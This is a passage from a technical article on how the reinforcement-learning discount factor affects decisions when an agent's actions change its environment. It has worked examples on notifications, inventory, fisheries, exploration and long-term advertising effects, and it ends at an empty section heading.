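# Myopic and far-sighted reinforcement learning when an agent's actions change its environment

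## Discounting, and what it means for an action to affect the future

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions, using the rewards that follow them. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. The designer has to decide how far ahead the agent's training should count rewards. A myopic, or short-sighted, learner trains only on the immediate reward, while a far-sighted learner trains on a weighted sum of rewards that reaches well beyond the next step. Short-sighted training is simpler, and in some problems it works just as well. In others it works very badly. For example, a fishing fleet that maximises each day's catch soon leaves few fish to catch. These problems differ in whether the agent's actions change the situations it will meet later.

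### A decision about one notification

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Twitter that decides whether to send users push notifications. At intervals, the system picks the most promising item of content for each user and either sends it to their phone or sends nothing. The two actions are sending and not sending. The reward is 1 if the user opens the notification and 0 otherwise, so not sending always earns 0.

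The state is the agent's situation at a given step, including whatever its earlier actions have changed. In the Twitter system, earlier actions change one part of the state, the "streak", which is the number of notifications in a row that the user has opened (a positive number) or ignored (a negative one). If a user with a streak of 3 ignores one notification, the streak becomes −1, not 2. The decision also depends on the user's type (one of six) and on a model's estimate of the chance that this user will open this item. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, such as "send if the estimated chance is above 5%".

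The designer chooses what goes into the state and the reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) has the same two actions, but its state includes features such as the time of the user's last visit and the number of visits in the past week, and its reward can include a penalty when a user switches notifications off. If neither the state nor the reward reflects a user's growing irritation, the agent won't account for it, however far-sighted it is.

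### The return and the discount factor

The return is the sum of present and future rewards, with later rewards weighted by the discount factor, written γ:

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action and γ is a number from 0 to 1. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k. When γ is 0, only r₀ counts, and the best notification policy is trivial. O'Brien and colleagues point out that any notification sent has some chance of being opened and an unsent one has none, so the myopic policy is to send every time. If the user later learns to ignore the app or deletes it, the lost rewards have zero weight.

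Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using a γ below 1. Discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction has no fixed end, because if no reward exceeds R, the return cannot exceed R/(1−γ). It also encourages the agent to get things done sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17.

We can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, use this reading to explain the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

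| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A small increase in γ, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the horizon ten times longer. Rewards beyond the horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight at each of the three non-zero values of γ. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. In Murphy's example, an agent acts every tenth of a second, and a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. For an app that makes two decisions a day, the same γ gives a horizon of ten days.

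### The Bellman equation

The return from sending a notification now depends on what the agent does afterwards, which makes it awkward to compute directly. The usual way round this is the Q-value, the estimated return from taking a given action in a given state, here on the assumption that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Since G₀ = r₀ + γG₁, the Q-value of one step can be written in terms of the Q-values of the next:

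Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. The present state s and the action a appear on the left. On the right, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, so this term is the value of the best continuation. The factor γ discounts that continuation by one step, and E averages over any randomness in the reward and the next state. Later rewards enter the equation only through s′.

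For notifications the equation is short enough to solve. Let p be the chance that the user opens the item, and V the value of the best continuation from a given streak. O'Brien and colleagues assume that the streak stays put when the system sends nothing, which gives:

Send: p · [1 + γV(streak up)] + (1 − p) · γV(streak down)

Don't send: γV(streak unchanged)

Sending is the better action when the top line is larger, and some rearranging turns that into a threshold for p:

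p > γ[V(unchanged) − V(down)] / (1 + γ[V(up) − V(down)])

The numerator is the discounted loss in future opens when the user ignores a notification. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and V is 2.1 after an open, 2.0 if nothing happens and 1.8 after an ignored notification. The threshold is then 0.18/1.27, or about 14%, so the agent should hold back any notification with a lower chance of being opened. If γ is 0, the threshold is 0 and the agent sends everything. The Twitter team solved the full version for every combination of user type and streak, so the live system only had to look up a threshold in a table.

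### The arrow that separates a bandit from an MDP

If the streak doesn't affect what users do later, the three V's are equal, so the numerator is 0 and the threshold is 0 for every γ. An agent with a horizon of a thousand steps would then behave exactly like the myopic one.

This holds well beyond notifications. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a decision problem in which the next state depends on the present state and action and, given those, on nothing earlier. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which actions affect the present reward but not which situations come next. Gazi and colleagues draw the two as causal diagrams that differ only in the arrow from the action to the next state, which the bandit lacks.

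Take the arrow away and the Bellman equation reduces to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γC(s)

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and C(s) is the expected value of whatever comes next. C has no a in it, because the action has no influence on what comes next. Changing γ therefore moves the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount and leaves their order alone. The action with the highest immediate reward is best at γ = 0 and still best at γ = 0.999. The situations can change by themselves, with the season or the time of day, so long as the agent's actions don't change them. (Murphy's definition of a contextual bandit is stricter, since it also makes each context independent of the one before, but the argument doesn't need that.) Put the arrow back, and C depends on the action too. Then γ can change which action comes out on top.

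In real problems, whether an action affects what the agent faces next often depends on whether the same person returns. In a clinical trial that treats each patient once, the next patient is a different person, so a contextual bandit is a reasonable description. Gazi and colleagues contrast this with HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that repeatedly sends walking suggestions to the same person, where they think a bandit is unlikely to fit. In online advertising, if the same people keep coming back, the adverts they see affect their later clicks, because people who keep seeing irrelevant adverts learn to stop noticing them. O'Brien and colleagues cite this effect as "ad blindness". It complicates Murphy's use of online advertising as a standard example of a contextual bandit, in which the web page is the context, the choice of advert is the action, and a click is the reward.

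γ matters only if an action's effect on the next state also affects a later reward. In the Twitter logs, users of every type opened more notifications after a run of opens and fewer after a run of ignored ones. These runs might have caused the change, but the same pattern would appear if some people ignored their phones on weekdays and opened everything at weekends. The team therefore scaled the effect by κ, the share of the correlation that they took to be causal, and tried several values. At κ = 0, the streak still changes each time a user opens or ignores a notification, but later opens don't depend on it, so the best policy is again to send every time.

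Even in a bandit, actions affect the future in one way, by changing what the agent knows. A system that never shows an advert doesn't learn how often people would click on it. Murphy handles this by treating the agent's beliefs about the rewards as a state, which turns the bandit into an MDP whose state is inside the agent. The result that every γ gives the same best policy applies to an agent that already knows the expected rewards, but γ does matter for an agent that plans its own exploration.

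### What we value and what we train with

So far γ has expressed how much later rewards are worth. It is also a setting on the learner that makes learning easier or harder, and the two values can differ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish them in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation discount is the γ that expresses what we care about. It is part of the problem, so lowering it changes the problem. The training discount (their term is "guidance discount factor") is the γ given to the learner, and it may be lower. Jiang and colleagues compute a policy with the training discount, then score it in the true environment with the evaluation discount. The planning loss is the gap between that score and the best achievable score, taken in the state where the gap is largest.

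If the agent had a perfect model of its environment, a lower training discount could save computation but could never improve the score. Real agents estimate their models from limited data, so a lower discount can sometimes improve it. At γ = 0, as long as no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are, so errors in estimating them don't affect which policy the agent chooses. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one under some set of transition probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, the count that Jiang and colleagues derive rises from 1 to at least 256 out of a possible 1,024, under mild conditions on the rewards. With more candidates, the agent is more likely to pick one that merely fits the noise in its data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) reached a similar conclusion by analyzing learning algorithms in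 *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. For a common family of these algorithms, lowering γ is mathematically the same as adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match.

O'Brien and colleagues say that the true discount factor for Twitter's system may be very close to 1, because the company cares whether someone still uses the platform a year from now. They add that such a high value is hard to measure and optimise, so they trained with a lower one, reasoning that any γ above 0 was probably closer to the real goal than γ = 0.

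Their live test shows how much the choice of policy depends on the evaluation discount. It ran for 33 days and compared several policies with the company's existing filter. The myopic policy, which sent everything, raised the number of notifications by about 17% and cut the open rate by 12%, but raised the number of daily users by 0.41%. The best of the far-sighted policies, which ran with a higher daily cap, sent about 6% fewer notifications than the existing filter and raised the open rate by 8%, but raised daily users by only 0.20%. The myopic policy therefore did better on daily users during the test. To prefer the far-sighted one, you have to value the open rate for its own sake or expect ignored notifications to do harm after day 33, which the test couldn't measure.

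### The learning rule is a separate choice

Two systems with the same discount factor γ can end up with different policies if their learning algorithms differ. Murphy writes the learning algorithm as a separate function, which takes the current policy and the latest experience and returns an updated policy.

The data are part of the learning rule. Twitter's logs came mostly from a period when the system sent everything, and they didn't record the times it sent nothing, so the team had to assume that sending nothing leaves a streak unchanged. Where data on each person are scarce, designers often pool the records of many users. This makes early decisions more stable, but Gazi and colleagues warn that it can pull everyone's policy towards what suits the average user.

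The Twitter team fitted an explicit model of how users respond and used it to solve the Bellman equation. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from logged decisions without such a model.

The last part is how people choose between versions of a learner, and here γ can be quite misleading. Twitter's older notification filter had no discount factor. It predicted only the chance that a user would open the next notification, and sent the notification if that chance was above a threshold. But the engineers had picked the thresholds by running live experiments and keeping the values that did best on a range of measures, including how many people still allowed notifications from the app. A low threshold that drove people away during a test would do worse on that measure. The filter held back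 notifications that a myopic policy would have sent, because the engineers' experiments formed an outer loop that selected for effects the prediction model ignored.

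## When short-sighted learning loses reward, and how much

Suppose that an agent has two actions to choose from, a and b, and that a has the higher immediate reward. A myopic learner picks a. From the Bellman equation, this is a mistake only if

γ · [V(after b) − V(after a)] > r(a) − r(b)

The right-hand side is the immediate reward that the agent gives up by taking b. The left-hand side is the discounted gain from ending up in a better state, where V(after b) is the expected value of the best continuation once the agent has taken b. The myopic choice is wrong when the gain is larger than the sacrifice. (The threshold for sending a notification is the same condition, solved for the chance that the user opens it.)

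A myopic learner does as well as any other if the possible next states are about equally valuable, or if the action with the highest immediate reward also leads to the better state. *Optimizing Patient Transitions to Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2022) gives a small example in which a hospital places patients of two types in two nursing facilities. Each facility may or may not have room, so there are eight possible situations. The myopic policy matches the optimal policy in seven of them, but in six of the eight the hospital has no choice of facility because at most one has room. In the two situations where both have room, the myopic policy makes the right choice for the second type of patient and the wrong one for the first.

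The cost of one mistaken choice is the difference between the two sides of the inequality. A myopic agent may make such mistakes again and again, so its total loss is the discounted sum of their costs along the path that it actually follows:

V(best policy) − V(myopic policy) = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …]

Here ℓₜ is the loss from the mistake at step t, and it is 0 whenever the myopic action is also the best one. Many small mistakes can add up to the same loss as a single ruinous one, but the two are hard to compare from the agent's later behaviour. For example, a fleet that has emptied its fishing ground makes no further mistakes because it has no good choices left.

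### Problems that need no looking ahead

In some problems, actions affect later states, but the agent can account for the whole effect without planning ahead. For example, a shop buys a product for 6 and sells it for 10, with daily demand equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Unsold units carry over to the next day. The state is the stock left over from yesterday, and the action is the level to which the shop tops up its stock each morning.

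A learner with γ = 0 treats leftover stock as worthless. It adds units until the chance of selling the next one falls to 60%, below which the expected revenue doesn't cover the purchase price of 6, so it tops up to 40. But a leftover unit saves the shop from buying one tomorrow, which is worth 6γ today. With γ = 0.95 that is 5.70, so an unsold unit costs the shop only 0.30, and the best level is 93. In the long run the shop buys only what it sells and makes 4 on each unit. Topping up to 40 sells 32 units a day on average and topping up to 93 sells almost 50, so the average daily profits are 128 and 199, and the γ = 0 learner earns 36% less.

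The shop can find the level of 93 by solving one day's problem with each leftover unit valued at 6γ, and it can use the same answer every day. Operations researchers call such a solution a "myopic optimum". The name is confusing because the solution depends on γ, and a learner with γ = 0 would miss it. Arthur Veinott worked out the inventory case in 1965, and *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Sobel, 1981) gave conditions for a myopic optimum in general decision problems.

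The reasoning behind them is short. Suppose the reward is a sum of one term for the action and one for the state, f(a) + g(s), and the next state depends on the action alone. The return can then be regrouped so that each action stands next to the state it produces:

G₀ = g(s₀) + [f(a₀) + γg(s₁)] + γ[f(a₁) + γg(s₂)] + …

Each bracket depends on only one action, so the agent can maximise each bracket's expected value separately. In the shop, f is the day's revenue minus 6 for each unit in stock after topping up, and g is 6 for each unit already in stock that morning.

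The sum is necessary because, if the reward multiplied s and a, the value of tomorrow's state would depend on what the agent does tomorrow, and the brackets would no longer separate. The next state has to depend on the action alone because otherwise today's action would also affect the states after that. The best action also has to remain available after the agent has taken it. The shop meets this condition because a day that starts with 93 units can't end with more. But a shop that opens with 120 units can't top up to 93, so it needs a separate argument. *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* (Köchel, 1985) showed by example that Sobel's assumptions were slightly too weak, and suggested several ways to strengthen them so that the solution is optimal from every starting state.

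Later work found more problems of this kind. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* (Sobel, 1990) applies new conditions to fish farming and to competing firms that advertise. *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* covers problems in which scaling up the state scales up the reward in a fixed way, with examples from investment and revenue management. These results reduce the computation that planning needs, but they don't justify setting γ to 0. That would require the action that maximises f(a) alone to maximise the whole bracket too.

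### Damage that heals

The next example breaks the first condition, because its reward multiplies the state by the action. Let s be how receptive an audience is, from 0 to 1, and let x be how heavily a company advertises to it:

reward = s·x − x²/2

next s = 1 − εx

Each advert is worth more when the audience is receptive. Advertising costs x²/2, and ε measures how much less receptive today's adverts make the audience tomorrow. We assume ε is below 1/2, because above that, alternating between heavier and lighter advertising can beat any steady level.

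A myopic learner takes the audience's receptiveness, s, as given and maximises the immediate reward by setting advertising, x, equal to s. Receptiveness then settles where s = 1 − εs, so the steady level of advertising is 1/(1+ε).

A far-sighted learner also counts the reward that today's adverts lose tomorrow. One more unit of x today lowers tomorrow's s by ε, which lowers tomorrow's reward by ε times tomorrow's x. At a steady level, the learner stops adding adverts when s − x = γεx. Substituting s = 1 − εx gives x = 1/(1+ε+γε), which is always lower than the myopic level.

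A steady level x earns x − (½+ε)x² per period. This is highest at x = 1/(1+2ε), the far-sighted level for γ = 1. The myopic level earns a fraction ε²/(1+ε)² less than this maximum.

| ε | Myopic level | Best steady level | Reward lost at γ = 0 | Reward lost at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.714 | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.556 | 8.2% | 1.6% |

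The losses are small because the reward is nearly flat around its peak. At ε = 0.4, the myopic learner advertises 29% too much and loses the square of that share of the reward, or about 8%. If ε is small, halving it cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. A designer who is fairly sure that the effect is weak and fades can therefore reasonably ignore it.

Even a learner with γ = 0.5 recovers most of the loss here, because the damage lasts for only one period. If the audience instead changes slowly, with s moving only a tenth of the way towards 1 − εx each period, the myopic learner's steady level and steady loss stay the same. But at ε = 0.4, a learner with γ = 0.5 now loses 6.4%, and one with γ = 0.9 still loses 1.8%. A learner needs a longer horizon to account for the same amount of damage when that damage takes longer to appear and heal.

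### Damage that doesn't heal

Now suppose a pond holds 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever the fleet leaves in the water grows by 5% before the next period, up to a maximum of 105 tonnes, and every tonne caught earns a reward of 1. A tonne left in the water becomes 1.05 tonnes one period later, so leaving it is worth 1.05γ. If 1.05γ is less than 1, catching it now is better. This is true of every tonne, so the fleet then catches all 100 at once.

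The threshold for γ is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. A fleet with a higher γ waits one period and then catches 5 tonnes every period after that. After 20 catches, its total equals the impatient fleet's 100 tonnes, and after 100 catches it reaches 500 tonnes. If we evaluate with a discount of 0.99, the sustained catch is worth 495 tonnes, so emptying the pond loses about 80% of the value.

Unlike in the goodwill example, a moderate γ doesn't help at all. A learner with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 steps, but it empties the pond just as a learner with γ = 0 does. The mathematician Colin Clark made this argument about commercially hunted animals in 1973. If a species grows more slowly than money in the bank, an owner who cares only about profit may do best to kill it off and invest the proceeds. If the owner's evaluation discount is below 0.952, emptying the pond isn't a mistake by the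 owner's standards. It is a mistake if the designer values later catches more than the training discount implies.

The assumption that the stock grows by 5% at every size makes the outcome extreme. Many real populations grow by a larger percentage when they are small, and the last fish are expensive to find, so a real fleet might stop before it had caught them all.

### How much patience a delay requires

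In the pond every tonne faces the same choice between a reward now and a slightly larger one a step later. More generally, suppose an agent can have a reward r now or a larger reward R after n steps. Waiting is better if γⁿR > r, which means

γ > (r/R)^(1/n)

The table gives this threshold for several delays and sizes of reward.

| R divided by r | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
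| 2 | 0.50 | 0.933 | 0.9931 | 0.9993 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.794 | 0.9772 | 0.9977 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.631 | 0.9550 | 0.9954 |

A bigger reward does not easily make up for a long delay. At 100 steps, making R ten times as large lowers the threshold only from 0.977 to 0.955. For long delays, the effective horizon the agent needs is roughly n divided by the natural logarithm of R/r. To wait 100 steps, it needs a horizon of about 145 steps if the later reward is twice as large, and about 44 steps if it is ten times as large.

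*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives the example of choosing between a reward of 10 now and 200 four steps later. The formula gives a threshold of γ = 0.47, and in the paper's table of Q-values, the action with the higher value changes between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5.

The same threshold applies when both rewards repeat. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that can stay where it is and earn a tiny reward on every step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 on every step. Because both rewards continue forever, the factor 1/(1−γ) cancels, and staying is better whenever the tiny reward is larger than γ to the power H. If the tiny reward is 0.01 and the walk takes 100 steps, the agent stays for every γ below 0.955. A designer who knows H and both rewards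 can calculate a γ high enough to make the agent walk. Denis proves that if the designer knows only two of these three values, then for any γ they pick, there is a problem consistent with what they know in which the agent stays.

An agent whose discount factor, γ, is just below the threshold can lose almost all the reward it could have earned. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested this with an agent that knew its environment perfectly, so ignorance couldn't affect the outcome. On each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or hold out for 1,000, which took six steps with no small rewards along the way. They ran 200 steps at different values of γ. At 0.4 and below, the agent always took the small reward and earned 792 in total. At 0.6 and above, it always held out and earned 33,000. At 0.5, the two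 strategies had nearly equal discounted values, even though holding out earned over forty times as much in total. The agent switched erratically between them, probably because its planner only approximated those values.

Costs can also make the agent put off a worthwhile task forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) uses a corridor with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and a goal at position 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and there are no further costs after that. The agent can also push against the wall at position 0, which costs 1 per step and leaves it where it is.

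At a discount factor of 0.9, pushing against the wall forever has a discounted cost of 10, while walking to the goal has a discounted cost of about 11.4. The optimal policy therefore never reaches the goal, and its undiscounted cost is infinite. The agent behaves this way at any discount factor below about 0.916. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that robotics should minimise real, undiscounted costs, such as time or energy, and stop counting them at the goal. That works well for tasks that end, and for tasks that go on indefinitely they suggest the average cost per step, which stays finite without discounting.

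### When a higher γ makes the choice worse

In the examples so far, raising γ has either left the agent's choice unchanged or improved it. Another example from Samiei and colleagues shows that raising γ can also make the choice worse. The agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch's discounted return is 50γ − 50γ², which is larger than 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72.

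| γ | Left | Right | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.0 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 | Left |

With a low γ, the 50 is discounted too heavily to outweigh the immediate 10. With a middling γ, the 50 counts for a good deal and the loss that follows counts for only about half as much, so the learner chooses the right branch. With a high γ, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the immediate 10 wins again. If we care about the plain sum of rewards, the left branch earns 10 and the right branch earns nothing, so a completely myopic learner chooses correctly and one with γ = 0.5 does not. Adding a little far-sightedness is therefore not always safe, because it can make a learner count a later gain while giving too little weight to the loss that follows.

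The fork divides the range of γ into three segments, each with its own best policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the general result that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the range from 0 up to 1 splits into finitely many segments, with one policy optimal throughout each. The number of segments is finite because only finitely many policies choose a fixed action in each state, and each one's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such curves can cross only finitely many times unless they coincide.

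This means there is always a last segment, which runs up to 1. A policy that is optimal throughout this segment is called Blackwell optimal. At the fork, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to go left. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal, and proves that it exists in any finite MDP. For the fork it is about 0.72. With any γ above this point, an ordinary solver for discounted problems will find a policy that also maximizes long-run average reward.

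The word "every" in the definition matters when policies tie. If the left branch instead pays 12.5, the highest value the right branch reaches at any γ, then going left is optimal for every γ. But at γ = 0.5 the two branches tie, and a solver could return the right one, which earns nothing in total. At any other γ, a solver is certain to go left. The Blackwell discount factor of this modified fork is therefore 0.5, because there are no ties above it.

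Denis calls any γ below the threshold of a Blackwell-optimal policy myopic, however long its horizon. The label is a useful warning in the pond, where it applies to γ = 0.95. But a γ below the threshold can lead to the wrong choice without always doing so. At the original fork, γ = 0 also counts as myopic, yet an agent with γ = 0 takes the left branch, which is the correct one.

We usually can't calculate the threshold and train just above it without knowing the environment in detail, and the delay table shows that the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1. Researchers are still working on general bounds. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends the question to two-player games. Fixing one player's policy leaves the other with an ordinary MDP, and a discount factor high enough for all the MDPs that arise this way is also high enough for the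 game.

Training with γ only just above the threshold is also risky. Denis tried it in a small problem with a nearby minor reward and a distant major one. In five runs he set γ less than a ten-billionth above the threshold, and the learner settled on the minor reward every time, after about 26 billion samples per run. The two policies' discounted values differed by less than the learner's error tolerance. When he raised γ from 0.847 to 0.85, all five runs found the right policy, even with a looser tolerance, but each needed about 100 billion samples.

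Keeping γ below 1 can still be useful. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Blackwell threshold in training language models to reason in fewer steps. When γ is above the threshold, the best policy is still one of the most accurate, but because γ is below 1, a correct answer is worth slightly more if it arrives sooner. In the proof's example, two policies always succeed and a third succeeds with probability p. When γ is above some threshold between p and 1, the best policy is the shorter of the two that always succeed.

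### Actions that change only what the learner knows

In all the examples above, the agent's actions change its environment. In a bandit, they change only what the agent knows, but that can still make the myopic choice wrong.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that fits online advertising. A website has shown two adverts a thousand times each and had 600 clicks on the first and 400 on the second. It has shown a third advert only five times and had two clicks. A greedy learner, which always picks the action with the highest estimated reward, will keep showing the first advert, probably forever, even though the evidence leaves about an 18% chance that the third is better. Testing the third advert would lose a few clicks now but could bring in extra clicks for as long as the site runs.

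A greedy learner can also settle on the worst option. Suppose three adverts have true click rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the learner starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the worst one first and gets two clicks in a row, its estimate for that advert rises well above 50%. With more trials the estimate approaches 70%, which is still above the 50% estimates for the other two, so the learner keeps showing the worst advert. It then permanently gets, on average, 20 fewer clicks per hundred showings than it would with the best one.

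One remedy is to pick an action at random occasionally, but this wastes trials. In the first example, half of the random trials that don't go to the leading advert would go to the second one, which has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling instead draws a click rate for each advert from the learner's current beliefs and shows the advert with the highest draw. Here it would show the first advert about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second almost never. Because the exploration comes from this learning rule, which has no discount factor, a learner trained only on immediate rewards can still explore well.

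An agent can also work out exactly what exploring is worth, and then γ matters a great deal. Suppose it has a safe option that pays λ on every step, and an untested one that pays 1 on every step with probability q and otherwise never pays anything. A single try reveals which. Trying it costs λ − q in expected immediate reward. With probability q, the agent then gains 1 − λ on every later step, so the condition from the start of this section becomes

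γq(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) > λ − q

The two sides are equal when λ = q/(1 − γ(1 − q)). This value is the Gittins index of the untested option, which is the safe reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between the safe option and the untested one. The statistician John Gittins proved that when there are several independent options, and each one changes only when the agent tries it, always picking the one with the highest index maximises the expected discounted return. The agent therefore doesn't need to plan over all the possible combinations of results.

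With q = 0.2, the index depends on γ as follows:

| γ | Gittins index of the untested option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

With γ = 0, the agent values the untested option at its average reward, 0.20. With γ = 0.99, it would give up a guaranteed 0.95 per step to try this option, which fails four times out of five, because one success keeps yielding reward for a very long time.

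As with outside states, an effect on the agent's knowledge doesn't always make the myopic choice wrong. *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels* (2013) studies an agent that can sense one of several communication channels at a time, each of which changes randomly in quality. The agent's choice affects both its reward and what it learns. The paper proves that, under four assumptions, sensing the channel with the highest expected immediate reward is optimal over any number of steps, finite or infinite.

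When information has long-term value, discounting can make an agent stop collecting it too early. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested this in a task with four options, where one gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1. Before committing to an option, the agent can make as many checks as it likes. Each check subtracts 0.5 from its reward and is right 80% of the time. They compared a planner that counts only rewards with one that also receives a bonus for the information it expects to gain, using 500 episodes at each value of the discount factor γ.

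| γ | With information bonus: checks | With information bonus: success | Reward only: checks | Reward only: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 59% | 2.1 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 60% | 2.1 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 86% | 2.4 | 64% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 86% | 3.5 | 70% |

Two checks were too few for the agent with the bonus. Its average reward was 5.3 to 5.4 at the two lower values of γ and 6.2 at the two higher ones, even after penalties for the extra checks. Cooper and Velasquez attribute the lower reward to the shorter horizon. Delay probably contributes too, because each check postpones the final reward by one step. If the agent expects a reward of about 8, waiting one step reduces its discounted value by 0.4 at γ = 0.95, nearly as much as the penalty for a check, but by only 0.08 at γ = 0.99.

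Raising γ did not always improve success. In a medical diagnosis task, the agent with the bonus again ran more tests at the higher values of γ, about ten instead of six, and its success rate rose from 86–89% to 97%. But in a third task, with only one kind of check, γ made almost no difference to success. In the four-option task, the planner without the bonus, which valued information only for the reward it would bring, was no more successful at a γ of 0.99 than at 0.9.

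## Measured losses from short-sighted decisions in advertising, health programmes and energy storage

The losses in the previous section depend on assumptions about how fast a pond refills or an audience recovers. Designers of a working system don't know those rates in advance and have to measure them, but an effect that builds up over a year is hard to see in a two-week test. Once they know the effect, they can give the system a longer horizon. They can also keep the short horizon and add an estimate of the later effects to the immediate reward, as the shop did when it valued each leftover unit at 6γ.

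### How Google measured what users learn about adverts

Each time Google shows a page of search results, it chooses which adverts to include and how many. Extra adverts can bring more clicks today, but they can also worsen ad blindness, in which users become less willing to click on adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied both this and the opposite effect, "ads sightedness", in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Users' willingness to click is the state that Google's actions change.

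An ordinary A/B test gives one group of users the present system, A, and another group a changed system, B. If B shows more adverts, the difference in clicks combines the direct effect of the extra adverts with the effect of what users have learned from them. Running the test for months gives users time to learn, but the direct effect also drifts with the season and other changes to the system, and even a small drift can hide the learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to correct for the drift with statistical models and gave up.

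They instead changed the experiment so that both groups go back to system A after several months. If the users who had B now click 3% less (an invented figure) than the users who had A throughout, the cause must be their past exposure, because both groups now see the same thing. However, this comparison gives no results until the treatment is over.

A second design gives results while the experiment is still running. Google adds another group that also gets B, but picks new members for it every day from a large pool of users who almost always get A. On any given day, this group and the long-term B group see the same system and differ only in what they saw before. In terms of the Bellman equation, the comparison holds the action fixed and varies the state.

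Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten system changes in this way. In each case, users' readiness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten curves. Researchers can therefore estimate the final level before users reach it, which helps shorten the studies. For example, a curve that covers half the distance in one month covers seven-eighths of it in three. A typical study lasted about three months.

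Users' readiness to click on adverts could rise or fall, depending on the adverts. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) traced the changes to the quality of the adverts that users had already seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of each advert and the quality of the page it linked to. They built a model that predicts the long-term change from measurements taken in a short test. The model is based on few data points, because each one required a months-long study, but its success is some evidence that the effect is real. Users in such a study have to keep the same browser cookie for months, which might make them unusual, but there is no obvious reason why advert quality would predict that bias.

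In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks adverts to include the long-term effect of showing each one. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile results pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this cut was good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figures. These gains came from a better reward measure. The auction still chooses adverts for one page at a time, but the score it maximises now includes an estimate of what users will learn.

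Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, studied the same problem on a page that mixes adverts with updates from a member's contacts. They too designed experiments to track how different adverts change members' behaviour over time.

### Twenty-one months of adverts on Pandora

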